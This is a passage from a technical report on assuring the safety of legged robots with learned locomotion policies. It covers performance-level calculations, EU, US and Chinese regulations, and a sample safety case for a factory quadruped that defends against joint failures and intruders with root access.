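| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. If the injury could be serious and people are rarely exposed but have little chance of escape, the required level is d.

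Engineers can establish level d without running a machine for three million hours, by calculating it from the parts' failure rates, their redundancy, and how many failures the self-tests catch. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily test finds any failed channel. If the channels fail independently, the chance of both failing on the same day is (24/100,000)², equivalent to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if 2 percent of failures disable both channels at once, for instance through a voltage surge, these add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then account for almost all of the total and limit the circuit to level d, when it would otherwise do far better.

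The same method doesn't work for a learned policy. No parts catalogue gives a failure rate for a network's weights, and a second copy of the policy makes the same mistake when it receives the same input. The calculation also fails if an intruder can reach both channels and disable them together.

Mantis Robotics (2026) claims level d for all 47 safety functions of a robot arm that works without a fence, and says the testing company SGS Fimko certified it. The arm doesn't have to balance, so stopping it is usually enough. A legged robot would need similar reliability from a function that lowers it to the ground, which is much harder to provide.

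### What European law requires

Several European laws apply to a legged robot, and they take effect at different times.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
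| December 2027 | Full product requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products, and the latest date for matching rules under the Machinery Regulation |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and forbids designs in which a power failure creates a hazardous situation. A robot standing on powered legs can't fully meet either requirement. Where the state of the art puts one of the regulation's goals out of reach, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. For a quadruped, this could mean a reserve battery that always holds enough energy for the robot to lie down.

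Under the regulation, an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A stop button may therefore make the robot lie down before the power goes off, and it would be hard to justify one that makes the robot fall on a worker.

The rules on tampering are stricter than those in the old robot standards. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. After the published break-ins to Unitree robots, a manufacturer would probably have to treat an attack over Bluetooth as foreseeable. The machine must also protect its safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption, identify the software installed on it, and collect evidence of any intervention. Records of interventions and safety software versions must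 remain available for five years, but they will help investigators only if an intruder with root access can't edit them.

A European standard on these points, EN 50742, was in final draft in 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The draft described in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) doesn't cover the safety of control systems, so meeting it would not show that a robot stays upright or falls safely.

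The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and equipment specifically for amusement parks. Exhibitors may also show robots that don't comply, if they put up a sign and protect people during demonstrations. These exceptions cover several of the settings where people now encounter legged robots.

Another rule requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, and a policy whose weights stay fixed after training may not count. A manufacturer could also argue that walking is the robot's ordinary function, not a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, includes components whose failure endangers people in its definition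 of a safety component. That definition fits a walking policy better, but it doesn't settle whether the high-risk rules apply to the policy.

The 2026 amendment also moves most of the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act until there are standards under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

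Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns somebody is exploiting a security flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026 (ENISA, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and the full product requirements apply more than a year later (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

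The reporting duty covers only flaws that malicious actors exploit, so a flaw that researchers demonstrate only on their own robots doesn't trigger it. UniBLEed, for example, could stay outside the duty unless somebody used it in an attack.

### Rules in the United States and China

The United States doesn't seem to have a federal safety rule specific to humanoids. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Voluntary standards can help show what a careful employer should do. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists R15.08 for industrial mobile robots, including a 2026 part on the user's responsibilities. A related ISO draft explicitly excludes actively balanced robots and refers to the separate ISO 25785-1 project.

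In February 2026, China presented its first national system of standards for humanoid robots, which includes a part on safety and ethics, according to Kommersant. Draft guidelines followed in August. *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (Itacanotizie.it, 2026) reports that the guidelines call for common test methods, capability grades and unique identifiers, and aim to have more than 200 companies promote and apply the standards by 2028.

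In December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would require a tamper-proof identifier for every robot and restrict emotional companionship, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The identifier could help investigators trace a robot after an accident, but the reported proposal includes no test for falls or altered joint commands. From 29 December, exporters also need licences for certain legged robots and joints. China cites national security as a reason for these controls, so a licence is not evidence that a robot is safe around people.

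### A sample case for a quadruped in a plant

Suppose the 50 kg quadruped from the earlier calculation autonomously walks a fixed route at up to 1 metre per second, on level floors in a plant closed to the public. A separate safety controller has its own sensors and can overrule the locomotion computer. The safety case's top claim is that the robot doesn't seriously injure a worker, whether a joint fails by accident or an intruder whose capabilities are within stated limits alters the joint commands. This claim depends on six others.

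The first claim is that the stated limits are real. Suppose the intruder has root access to the locomotion computer but can't change the drives' firmware or the safety controller. The controller blocks any command that would put a joint's torque more than 6 newton-metres from what the robot needs to balance. To support the claim, an outside team would start with root access and try to get past the controller, while instruments on the motors checked whether any larger error got through. The manufacturer would also measure torque errors in hot and worn actuators, because the controller can't prevent accidental errors that arise inside a motor. The published break-ins show that root access is a realistic assumption. There seems to be no published test in which security experts tried to bypass a safety controller on a legged robot. Nesti and colleagues came closest with their isolated controller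 on a rover, but they didn't try to break the isolation.

The robot has to stay upright within the 6 newton-metre limit. Sufficient evidence would include new adaptive searches against the complete system, followed by 300 rope trials without a fall under each of the strongest attacks. Those trials would support a fall rate below 1 percent for those attacks. The best hardware evidence so far comes from the retrained ANYmal, which newly trained attackers couldn't topple, but they falsified its inputs and didn't alter its joint commands. The joint attacks on policies for Ant and the G1 were run only in simulation.

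If the robot meets a larger error, it has to detect the problem while it can still lie down safely:

detection time + takeover time < time until a controlled descent becomes impossible

If a controlled descent becomes impossible after 0.5 seconds and the backup needs 0.1 seconds to take effect, detection must take less than 0.4 seconds. The slowest detections matter most, so an average detection time isn't enough. The detector from Zhong and colleagues found accidental faults on a Go2 in about 0.05 seconds, but nobody seems to have tested it against an intruder trying to avoid detection.

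It is also unclear how much time the robot has to respond to an attack. Sabouri lists quadrupeds among systems that corrupted sensor readings destabilise in less than 50 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues' attacking network took more than a second on average to topple a simulated robot with pushes and false commands. Sabouri's figure comes from a category in a comparison table, not from measuring joint attacks, and is probably too pessimistic for small errors. If it were right for some larger joint error, even a detector that took 50 milliseconds would be too slow, and the safety case couldn't rely on detection for that error.

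The safe state is lying on the floor with the motors off. Testers should start descents at different points in the stride, with each of the twelve joints disabled in turn and the locomotion computer sending hostile commands. The electronics that start the descent also need a performance level calculation. SafeFall has made a real humanoid land more softly, and a recovery policy has rescued a real quadruped from an inexperienced policy, but neither test included a hostile joint command. Lying down isn't reliably safe on a staircase, so this plant would have to close any stairs to workers before the robot used them.

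The defences must also leave normal walking intact. If the robot keeps lying down for no reason, workers may walk up to see what is wrong, and a supervisor may switch off the detector. A 3,000-hour field trial on the actual route, with a count of unnecessary takeovers, would provide evidence that walking is unaffected. ANYmal followed speed commands almost as well after retraining as before, but the hardware tests of defences described earlier were short experiments, not months of routine work.

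Finally, all this must still be true after an update. New policy weights need new searches and rope trials, because Hopper's scores changed so much during fine-tuning that results from one version could be badly wrong for the next. Sufficient evidence would be a complete set of results for the exact software version on the robot. No manufacturer of legged robots seems to have published one.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an owner's change to a robot can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on a manufacturer's duties. A buyer who installs a new "combat" routine, like the one Unitree blamed on a G1 buyer, might therefore become responsible for making the altered robot safe.

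### Should a learned policy carry any of the claim?

One position is that the safety case should give the learned policy no credit, so the safety controller and distance from people must prevent injuries however the policy fails. Nesti and colleagues' architecture follows this principle. Two strong arguments support the position. First, nobody can calculate a performance level for a policy, and testing one to level d would take at least three million failure-free hours, with results that an update would make obsolete. Second, an intruder with root access can replace the policy, however good it is. A small safety controller is also easier to inspect than the policy and changes less often.

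The opposing argument is that balance is a safety matter on a legged robot. A saw's safety system only has to stop the blade, but a quadruped's backup has to keep the robot balanced long enough to lie down. Cai, Mao and colleagues argue that a fixed, model-based backup becomes unreliable on terrain that doesn't fit its model. The best backup may therefore be another learned policy, and excluding learned policies from the safety case could mean using a worse backup.

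The main policy also determines how often the backup has to take over. Suppose the backup fails in one takeover out of 100. If it has to take over once every 10 hours, the robot falls about once every 1,000 hours. With a better main policy that needs the backup only once every 1,000 hours, the robot falls about once every 100,000 hours. In this example, the choice of main policy changes the rate of accidental falls a hundredfold, even if the safety case does not rely on that policy.

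Separation also has practical limits. If the quadruped takes 0.5 seconds to detect a problem and fall, and its body reaches a metre, the earlier calculation gives a separation distance of 2.25 metres, which is more than many walkways allow. The quadruped could instead lie down before a worker gets too close, so that it can't fall on them. Driverless trucks already use safety-rated laser scanners to detect people, but a scanner on a walking robot tilts with every step and may miss someone, so the manufacturer would have to test it on the moving robot.

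For this plant, the safety case can reasonably rely on the policy for a modest claim about accidents, such as less than one fall in 1,000 hours, because field trials can test that claim. It should not rely on the policy for protection against an intruder with root access, who can replace the policy. The safety controller has to protect workers from that intruder, and the robot has to lie down before workers come within reach. If the robot can't do its job under those conditions, the plant should fence off the robot's route or keep workers out while it walks.
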